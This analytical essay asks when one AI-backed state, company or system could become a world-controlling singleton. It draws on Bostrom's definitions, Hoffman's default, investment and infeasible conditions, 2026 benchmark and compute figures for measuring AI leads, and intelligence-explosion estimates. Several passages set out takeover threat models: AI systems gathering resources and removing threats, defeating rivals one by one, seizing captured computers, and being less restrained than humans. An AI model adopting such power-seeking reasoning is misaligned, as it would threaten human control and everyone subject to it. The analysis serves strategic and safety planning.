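# When a single AI-backed power could come to control the world, and what each case means for strategy

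## What a singleton is and the three conditions to tell apart

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands at the highest level and no rival can unseat it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and it is now used in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where some people expect the first state or company with a sufficiently advanced system to outgrow every competitor and rule the rest. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call that expectation the dominance doctrine. They also describe an extinction doctrine, on which AI escapes human control, and a replacement doctrine, on which AI takes over much human work without any one actor prevailing over all others. Much of the disagreement between the dominance and replacement doctrines is about how large leads in AI are, whether they grow,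 and whether they turn into power. A government, company or funder has to take some view of this before it can plan, because a singleton that will form unless somebody prevents it calls for a very different plan from one that nobody could create.

### Bostrom's definition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) attributes two powers to a singleton's highest-level agency. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A state that could repel every attack but could not control what happened beyond its borders would have only the first power, so it would not be a singleton. The size of the domain also matters. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Many singletons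 could exist in the same universe, however, if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) whose plans no other entity could thwart. Other examples have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same fundamental values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as a single agency. He also imagines a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people obey it and can detect and punish those who do not, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. To count as a singleton, the code must also be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society,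 so a universal ban on murder would presumably not qualify.

A world government in the ordinary sense is only one type of singleton. A singleton doesn't have to govern closely. It could contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions that its inhabitants rarely noticed. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry says that a singleton might also obliterate civilisation on coming to power. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. He thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that one is more likely than not to form eventually.

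### Being able to dominate, and doing it

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the related term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, written for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) separates the question of whether any project will gain such an advantage from the question of whether it will then use the advantage to form a singleton.

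A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between competitors, so no fixed level of ability guarantees it. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the winner must keep withstanding attacks, including attacks with weapons that do not exist yet.

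The usual example of an unused advantage is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. The United States never launched one. But it is not certain that the Americans had a decisive advantage, so the episode is better evidence of restraint than of the power to dominate. A commenter under Grace's post observed that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it.

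Bostrom argues, according to Dialogue Review, that the kinds of considerations that restrain human governments would restrain an AI system much less. For example, people seldom stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A movement that seizes power with 60% support has to fear a split within the 60%. War takes lives and money, and the public may refuse to accept those losses. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) replies that a system with several objectives might rank another course above seizing power. That is fair, but Bostrom's claim is comparative, and it holds as long as AI systems are on the whole less inhibited than people.

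Some later writers have changed the definition. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post, adds a requirement of willingness, so that an actor has the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The post's reason is that a terrorist group might want to use a weapon that killed nearly everybody, but no democracy would consider it. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sets a stricter standard for ability, requiring an effective countermeasure to every possible move by the opponents.

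Bostrom's separation of ability from use works better for planning. Ability changes with technology, and outsiders can at least try to estimate it, whereas the will to use it can change with an election or a coup. Anyone who wants to prevent a singleton would therefore be unwise to rely on the scruples of today's leaders. The blog post is still right that an advantage one actor could use may be worthless to another.

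### Three conditions

*Paths to singleton* (Hoffman 2016), an outline on his blog, starts by observing that strong agents mostly trade with much weaker ones instead of taking everything they have. Conquest takes a lot of resources, and a weaker party's most valuable asset is often its people, who are much less productive when enslaved. AI might remove both obstacles. A system far stronger than each of its rivals could defeat them one by one using few resources, and because software is easy to copy, it could run captured computers about as productively as their former owners did.

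To see when this would happen, Hoffman models the world as a set of agents, each of which tries to increase its power as fast as it can. He finds three possible results, which he leaves unnamed. Short labels make them easier to keep apart:

Default condition: a singleton is likely to arise even if nobody deliberately sets out to create one.

Investment condition: a singleton is feasible, but only for someone who spends far more on it than short-run profit would justify.

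Infeasible condition: nobody can achieve a singleton, or it costs more than it is worth to anyone who could try.

The boundaries between the three conditions can be written in simple notation, which is not Hoffman's. Let L be the lead that ordinary profit-seeking would give the front-runner, and D the lead it would need to dominate. Let C be the cost of raising L to D, and V the value of a singleton to a potential backer. If L ≥ D, the default condition holds. If L < D but C ≤ V for at least one potential backer, the investment condition holds. If no amount of spending can close the gap, or C > V for every potential backer, a singleton is infeasible. Whether the default condition holds therefore depends only on technology and markets. The boundary between investment and infeasibility also depends on how much potential backers value a singleton. A dictator may value ruling the world far more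 than a company's shareholders would, so a singleton could be worth the cost to a state even if it is not worth it to any firm.

Hoffman adds foresight to the model in stages. At first no agent has any, and each follows what he calls a greedy strategy, taking whatever brings the quickest reward. A firm, for example, sells access to its best system for the revenue, without considering what its customers might become in ten years. He then lets one agent look ahead while it assumes that everyone else is still chasing short-run rewards. That agent, perhaps a government or a very rich individual, might give up profit now to build a lead large enough for a singleton, or might pay to hold back someone else's lead. In the last stage, several agents look ahead and expect the others to do the same, so they can race, bargain, or combine against whoever is in front.

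The opening stage is unrealistic, because governments and companies do look ahead. Amadori and colleagues count Meta and Alibaba among the firms that explicitly aim at superintelligence. Hoffman defends the starting point by comparing it to a burning building. A forecast of what happens to the occupants has to account for the firefighters. But it helps to know what the fire would do without them, because a fire that threatens the whole street will bring more engines than one that is about to burn itself out. Similarly, an actor with foresight decides how much to spend on creating or stopping a singleton by looking at what would happen if nobody spent anything.

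This baseline is hard to observe because the present gaps between AI developers already reflect export controls, subsidies and investors' bets on dominance as well as ordinary competition. An estimate of L has to remove the effects of the first three, and there is no clean way to do that.

### What the framework assumes

Hoffman lists his background assumptions without defending them, since most come from *Superintelligence*. He assumes that somebody will eventually build AI systems smarter than humans, and that there is no limit in principle on how smart they can be. How much of the framework applies to any actual case depends on four further assumptions.

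Hoffman assumes that AI systems will behave as if they had goals and chose the actions that led to the outcomes they ranked highest. He also assumes that they will gather resources and remove threats, because doing so helps with almost any goal. If this is wrong and advanced AI remains a tool, his answer is that an intelligence without goals is either irrelevant or a resource for some agent that has them. Most of the framework then still applies, with states and firms as the contenders instead of AI systems. But we can no longer expect that whoever can take over will do so, because people may hold back. The claim that a singleton, once formed, always lasts is also weaker in this case, since Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won an AI race might not remain internally stable. The default condition therefore becomes less likely, while the investment condition is nearly unaffected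 because it already assumed a deliberate backer.

Hoffman next assumes that more intelligence gives more power. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, finds the same assumption at the root of Bostrom's argument and objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. Without a measure, it is hard to say how much power a given lead in intelligence would bring. Takahashi offers a reason to think it would bring little. To outwit rivals, an agent must predict them, and for many problems the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each further variable doubles the work, a thousand times more computing power allows an agent to handle only about ten more variables. Among agents with roughly similar physical resources, a slight edge in prediction would then not bring dominance, and a secure advantage would take orders of magnitude more computation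 than anyone else had. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the related argument that opponents adapt, so a strategy fitted to their past behaviour starts to fail as soon as someone uses it.

If intelligence gave no power, a lead in AI could not produce a singleton, either by default or by investment. It is more plausible that intelligence has steeply diminishing returns, which would raise D, the lead required, and so move the world from the default condition towards the investment condition, or past it. Takahashi notes, however, that an agent that gained a large resource advantage by luck might still make it permanent before the others could catch up.

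The remaining assumption is that agents with the same goals coordinate well enough to be treated as a single agent. Much depends on who controls the copies. Grace writes that instances of one AI system might together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control different instances. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way. Shulman (2010) supports the assumption in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He argues that evolutionary pressure on emulations, which are software copies of human brains, would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson restates the argument in general terms, saying that coordination brings huge gains, shared values make it easier, and groups give up little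 by sharing values internally.

Loyal copies would still face physical limits. Takahashi points to the speed of light and to a theorem about distributed computing: when the links in a network fail, its parts cannot all stay consistent with each other and also keep responding. Copies scattered around the world must sometimes wait for one another or act on old information. He grants that patience often solves the problem, so the limit matters mainly in a fast contest. If copies do not act as one, the spread of a single company's model across the world is weak evidence of how concentrated power is. An observer would have to count controllers instead of models, and a conqueror would gain less from copying than Hoffman supposes.

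### When cooperation amounts to a singleton

In a comment under Hoffman's outline on 26 May 2016, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt questioned how the definition applies to a world where actors with originally distinct goals cooperate closely enough to act consistently as one. They might, for instance, trade utility functions, each adopting a compromise goal to avoid the losses from fighting. Cotton-Barratt would have counted such a world as a singleton, but he asked whether Hoffman meant to classify it that way or as a stable multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers each keep control of some resources.

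The original definition supports Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom's converging cultures and self-enforcing code both turn many agents into one agency, and the EA Forum entry on singletons likewise requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. Hoffman replied on 7 June that the line was "a bit blurry" and called this a major weakness of any attempt to partition the possibilities cleanly. He gave an example from each side. In the first, most of the world's AI systems agree to share power and build an overseer that could take over any of them at will but only enforces the agreement. In the second, which is plainly multipolar, they never build an overseer because they gain more by expanding into unclaimed resources than by fighting, and they trade as the occasion arises.

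Bostrom's two powers help with the cases in between, where the test is whether anything could stop a member that changed its mind. The overseer could do this, but a treaty that its members are free to leave could not. Enforcement comes in degrees, however, so some cases remain unclear. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* even says that an enforceable treaty creating one international AI project, with strong punishments for countries that defected, would give the project's joint leadership a decisive strategic advantage without any explicit violence.

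Hoffman remarks in his reply that, without foresight, agents with different values have little incentive to invest in advance in a system that keeps them cooperating. A cooperative singleton therefore belongs under the investment condition, with several founders sharing the investment, and has little bearing on what happens by default. But the possibility of one makes infeasibility harder to establish, because proof that no power could conquer the others would not show that they could never agree to merge.

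### The order of judgement

Assessing whether a single AI-backed power could take control starts with the size of the leader's present lead. The next questions are whether that lead would grow or shrink if everyone merely pursued profit, and at what point economic feedback would put the follower permanently out of reach. Control also requires the leader to overcome resistance and keep overcoming it. If ordinary competition would carry a front-runner all the way to control, the default condition holds. If not, the investment condition holds when a singleton is worth more to its most likely backers than a deliberate attempt would cost, and the infeasible condition holds when it is not. The choice of strategy comes next, first assuming that rivals are not planning ahead and then assuming that they are. It also has to allow for the chance that the evidence never settles which condition holds.

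## Measuring how far ahead the leader is

Analysts can measure a front-runner's lead as a gap in test scores, a length of time, or a larger share of the chips, money and researchers that go into building AI. These measures can give very different results. China was about three months behind the United States in December 2026 judging by its best downloadable model, but nearly two years behind in computing power, based on 2025 figures.

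### Test scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62, calculated from the five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra given in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The three companies' models were therefore within four points of each other.

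At least five models held or shared first place in ten weeks that autumn. In June, Claude Fable 5 had been nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its successor, Fable 5.1, was alone in first place on 1 September, but GPT-6 Astra had tied it by 9 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's score at the end of the month. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on 27 October, and Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it a day later, although only selected users had access to Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic retook first place with Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November (Voss, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, 2026).

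The day before Carbon appeared, Google's best model on the index had 50 points and the leader had 58. Google had presumably finished most of its work on Carbon by then, so the eight-point gap reflected launch timing more than how far Google was behind.

Scores, and the gaps between models, also change when the tests change. Artificial Analysis revised its index six times between September and November 2026. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Later that month it scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes GPT-6 Astra as performing much like its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier set of tests, but it scored six points higher than Sol on version 4.3.

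Even on a fixed set of tests, a small gap may not mean much. One of the nine tests has 70 scientific tasks and carries 15% of the weight, so a model that solved 14 more of them would gain three points overall, the entire gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Scores also depend on how much is spent on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task cost ten times as much. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task and Gemini 4 Neon $6.44, so Anthropic's four-point lead over Google may partly come from using more computation per task.

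An average also hides differences between skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 12 points behind the leader overall in late October, yet it had the best score of any model on one of the two coding tests. Testing different subjects can change which model leads. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

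Some of these problems have a statistical remedy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* describes a method for placing many models and many tests on one scale, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has an ability θ, and each test has a difficulty b and a slope a. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The score is near zero when θ is far below b and near 100% when θ is far above b. In both cases the test gives little information about which of two models is better, and the method gives it little weight. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together and compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point step should represent the same gain in ability anywhere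 on the scale, but it may not bring the same gain in revenue or power.

### Lags in time

A clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. Nobody can observe this until the follower gets there, so analysts usually measure the lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. If G is the gap in ability, the lag is G divided by the leader's past rate of progress, and the lead is G divided by the follower's future rate. The two are equal only if the follower crosses the gap as fast as the leader did.

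Most published estimates concern open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model reached each open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is designed to keep the same scale over the years. On 3 December 2026 the open-weight leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

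Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day, as any follower's lag does until it releases another model. An estimate made just before a release therefore makes the follower look much further behind than one made just after. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, or eight points on its index.

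Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives nearly the same figure from different data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person. Mozilla found that, on this measure, the best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, and a factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the open models lagged by 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months.

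A four-month lag is probably an underestimate for work that differs from the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on those with public questions, but at eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch says open-weight developers may tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do, which would make its estimate too low. When Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in the autumn, it moved most of the index to private questions or held-out answers, and the open-weight gap grew from three points to twelve. That fits this explanation, but the new version also contains more science, where Kimi is weakest, so private questions may not be the only reason.

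### Turning points into months

Raschka's figures are enough for a worked conversion. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Fable 5.2. To turn this into months we need a recent rate of progress, and Anthropic's own releases supply one. Fable 5 reached at least 323 points on 9 June, Fable 5.1 reached at least 337 on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 reached 368 on 9 November. Treating the first two scores as exact gives these rates:

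| Period in 2026 | Points gained | Points per month | Months needed for 31 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June to 9 November | 45 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| 9 June to 1 September | 14 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 September to 9 November | 31 | 13.7 | 2.3 |

The central estimate is three and a half months, with a range from a little over two months to six. This range allows only for uncertainty about the rate. If the gap could also be wrong by five points in either direction, the range widens to two to seven months. The estimate assumes that Moonshot will improve at a pace Anthropic has recently managed.

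The same conversion gives a much shorter lead over OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than a model released about ten weeks earlier, so at that pace OpenAI would need six weeks to make up three points. Artificial Analysis publishes whole numbers, so the true gap could be anywhere from two to four points, which would take four to eight weeks to close.

### Chips, money and researchers

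One advantage of comparing shares of inputs, such as computing power, is that developers cannot tune them to a test. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters. In early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Companies owned roughly 80% of the total, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. The largest single cluster, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 chips. These numbers are old for a field that changes so fast, and the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

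The same paper also reports that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months. A fivefold difference is 2.3 doublings, so if Chinese capacity grew at that rate, it would take about 21 months to reach the American level. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind on Raschka's measure. Part of the explanation may be that American companies divide their chips among several rival projects and use many of those chips to serve customers, so no single project has five times the computing power of its Chinese competitor. Chinese developers can also learn from models that others have built. Computing power is therefore better evidence of what a country could do if it concentrated its resources than of how far ahead its companies are.

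Revenue is a rough guide to how much computing power a company will be able to buy. Willison (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports annualised revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic in July 2026 and more than $40 billion for OpenAI in August. OpenAI was ahead a year earlier. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI was at $13 billion in August 2025, while Anthropic had reached only $9 billion by the end of that year. Revenue doesn't capture all of an AI developer's resources, since a company like Google can pay for AI out of other businesses and a state can pay for it out of taxes.

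Researchers are harder to count in a useful way, so some comparisons use what they produce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. This kind of count gives a model that leads the field the same weight as one that merely keeps up. Headcounts are also becoming less informative because AI systems now do part of the researchers' work.

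### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the work Claude had led, so the estimates depend on how those models distinguish leading work from assisting with it. The models may also be poor judges of work by a system similar to themselves. The increase is probably too large to come entirely from the way the models rated the work, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

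The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing what to try next is more central to research than writing code, so this result is more informative than the 80% in the headline.

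Claude's share of the work is different from how much it speeds up the research. If the 26% were a share of the human labour that the research would otherwise have needed, and Claude did its part instantly, the research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast, plus whatever Claude's help with the other 74% added. This is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), in which the company said that research was significantly faster with AI but that it did not believe it was yet twice as fast.

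None of these figures measures a lead, because a lead depends on the difference between companies. If OpenAI and Google have automated as much of their research as Anthropic has, all three are speeding up together.

### Models that the rankings miss

Public rankings cover only the models that developers allow outsiders to test, and may measure weakened versions of those. For example, Anthropic's Fable models have safeguards that pass some requests to a less capable model. Artificial Analysis scores them with this fallback in place, while Anthropic's staff may be working with something better.

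Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a developer holding a model back. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, saying it was too good at hacking for general release. These organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The first public model of the same class, Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Rankings of public models understated what Anthropic had for those nine weeks. They had also done so for an unknown period before April, without outsiders knowing.

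Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that in April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical benefit for finding them was unclear. The number of recorded flaws had risen sharply under Project Glasswing, but according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the review, spending on the search had surged too, and nobody could separate the model's effect from that of the spending.

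*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, in a field where performance was already rising quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, doubts that the model broke the trend, once its greater size and the time since earlier releases are accounted for. But he regards the renewed ability to build larger models as effectively a break in itself. This disagreement matters less for measuring a lead than it may seem, because a developer that is first to build a larger model is ahead whether or not the model fits the existing trend.

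A model seven months ahead of trend may be less than seven months ahead of OpenAI, because the trend is a line through many developers' models and a rival may be above it. Rivals may also have unreleased models, in which case the public gap could be larger than the real lead rather than smaller. Mythos Preview shows that a developer can keep a significant advance out of general use for at least two months, and that its lead may be long in one skill and slight in a closely related one.

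### What the leads imply for the three conditions

The default condition holds only if ordinary competition gives someone a large enough lead to dominate. On the late-2026 figures, the leading company was about six weeks ahead of the next. If Anthropic also had a private model as far ahead of its public one as Mythos Preview was, and OpenAI had nothing comparable, the lead would be about fifteen weeks. Either lead is evidence that the default condition does not hold today, unless a few months would be enough to overpower everyone else. That depends on military and political resistance, which test scores don't measure.

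The same evidence can suggest a larger lead for a country than for a company operating in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so a United States government that took control of all three would be competing with China instead of with any of them. Its lead would be between three and ten months, depending on the test, and it would have several times as much computing power as China.

A small lead today is also equally consistent with the investment condition and the infeasible condition. Companies have so far sold access to most of their best systems soon after building them, so nobody has observed how large a lead a backer would gain by keeping such systems private and spending the computing power on the next ones. A single measurement also doesn't show whether a six-week lead is growing to six months.

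## Judging whether a lead grows when nobody aims at control

A front-runner that is six weeks ahead today will be further ahead next year only if its progress helps it more than it helps its rivals. Suppose again that everyone takes the quickest reward available. Whether the lead grows by default then depends mostly on how quickly research results reach competitors and how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

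### Progress that spreads and progress that accumulates

*Paths to singleton* contrasts two kinds of AI market. In one, developers sell each new algorithm as soon as it works, and licence revenue is their main reason to keep inventing. Anyone with capital can buy the same methods, so no developer's research keeps it ahead for long. Power might still become concentrated, but only through the ordinary accumulation of wealth. Hoffman makes an exception for cases where returns on investment accelerate so quickly that one buyer acquires most of the world's resources before the others can adjust.

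In the other market, projects don't sell much of what makes an AI system good. Each keeps its algorithms, data and know-how and uses them to improve its own AI, which then helps it produce more of them. A rival with plenty of money therefore can't catch up just by buying them. Hoffman thinks that selling these resources favours a multipolar outcome, while keeping them could favour a singleton. He suggests that the leading project might stop using its AI to make money and devote it entirely to self-improvement, gaining a lead that lasts long enough for the project to take control.

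That last step seems out of place in a model without foresight, because the project gives up income now for power later. Hoffman partly answers this by arguing that the pursuit of income and the pursuit of power can coincide. Suppose that investing in intelligence is always more profitable than any other investment, and that the project either cannot borrow or has outgrown the supply of capital. A firm that wants only money will then put everything it has into intelligence. If returns to intelligence are also increasing, the firm could gain an insurmountable lead without aiming at control.

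### Forces that keep competitors close

Today's leading companies fall between the two markets, because they keep the weights of their best models secret but rent out the use of them. Hoffman expects renting to work much like selling, because a rich rival could use the most powerful AI available to help build its own. The effect should get stronger as rented systems get better at AI research. It would end if the leader kept its best system for itself, but an owner following short-run gains would do that only if using the system for research earned more than offering it as a product. Renting also helps the leader, which can spend the revenue on chips.

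Leaks have a similar effect, and a follower can benefit from them without stealing anything. Just knowing that a method works saves the follower from trying methods that don't. Hoffman points out that followers might therefore catch up faster than the leader can make new advances. This advantage is greatest when a result is hard to find but easy to reproduce, and smaller when reproducing it takes chips that the follower doesn't have.

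Diminishing returns hold back the leader directly. Hoffman gives the example of a specialist who can save a restaurant half a cent per transaction. That is $500 a year for a restaurant with 100,000 annual transactions, which would not cover the specialist's fee, but $2.5 million for a chain of 5,000 such restaurants. Likewise, for an economy of a given size, there is a level of AI beyond which further research costs more than it earns. Companies below that level profit by catching up to it, and a company already there has no reason to go further until the market grows. Competitors should therefore end up at similar levels, unless intelligence becomes the best investment available at every level.

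### Prestige and sudden gains

Some forces favour the leader. The best researchers like to work with each other and on the most advanced projects, so a company with a good record can recruit people whom money alone would not attract. Hoffman thinks this could give one project a significant lead well before AI takes over much of the research. Prestige matters less once AI systems do most of the work. It is also hard for a totally secret project to gain prestige, because outside researchers don't know it exists.

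A project might also gain a large amount of some resource at once. Hoffman argues that a big enough windfall could overcome a market that strongly favours a multipolar outcome. His examples include money, computing hardware, training data and an algorithmic insight that makes further discoveries much easier. Most of these would arrive slowly and in public. Large hardware orders take time to fill, and other people notice them. An AI that could do every job better and more cheaply than people might bring in enormous revenue, but only if many people cooperated with the change. Regulators could respond, and a rival could reach the same level before the leader had gained much from being first.

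An algorithmic insight is different because a project can use it at once without anyone's cooperation. It is also the hardest windfall to forecast, since anyone who could describe the insight in advance would already have it. Hoffman also considers theft of money or computing power, but theft is closer to conflict than to ordinary competition.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

The main reason to expect a private lead to grow is that AI may take over AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who made this argument in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

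Forty-three years later, Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, spent weeks arguing on a blog about whether a generally intelligent AI could very quickly improve its own capabilities ("foom"). Their arguments appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways as different people built on each other's inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected an explosion, and in a 2013 report suggested it might take anything from years to seconds.

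Hanson's examples are inventions that other people could adopt, while Yudkowsky was thinking of a feedback loop that could run inside one system. Much of their dispute is therefore about Hoffman's two markets as well as speed. Neither side could settle the dispute by analogy, because whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to AI research, which have to be measured.

The modern version of the argument has four steps:

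1. AI systems become able to do all the work of human AI researchers.
2. A company runs many copies of them, so the amount of research labour jumps.
3. The extra labour produces better software, which lets the same chips supply still more labour.
4. If each doubling of research labour yields more than one doubling of software quality, every round is faster than the one before.

Good assumed the last step, but Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example of how it could fail. The first automated researchers build successors that perform twice as well, those successors manage only a 1.5-fold gain, and progress slows almost as soon as it starts.

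Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated the returns and argued that they could be high enough for progress to accelerate. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), develops the estimate in detail. It defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research labour spent on it doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The estimate starts from data on computer vision and then goes through several adjustments:

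| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| No growth in the chips available for experiments | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The paper's estimate of r has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and the paper puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. The result is fragile because each adjustment is a rough judgement and the median is close to the threshold for acceleration. For example, leaving out only the adjustment for improvements made after training lowers r to about 0.8, and progress would then not accelerate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticises such estimates for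 relying on weak data and misspecified models, although it finds suggestive evidence of increasing returns.

Even above the threshold, progress can accelerate slowly. In the follow-up's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where p measures how much researchers working in parallel add to the pace. With the median values p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. With the same p, it takes 14% less time if r = 3.6 and 37% more if r = 0.4. In the model, r also falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, r reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits, and progress slows from then on.

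Most of the speed in the median case therefore comes from the initial jump. The paper assumes that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that this makes software progress about eight times faster, with a range from two to 32. It estimates about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. Both probabilities assume that full automation has already happened.

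### Whether computing power limits the speed

To test an idea, AI researchers often have to train a model on scarce chips. If computing power is a strict requirement, adding researchers soon stops helping much. Let L be research labour and E the computing power available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start, and suppose that research output is 2/(1/L + 1/E). Doubling L then raises output by only a third, and even unlimited labour can at most double it. Economists call such inputs complements, and they call inputs substitutes when enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

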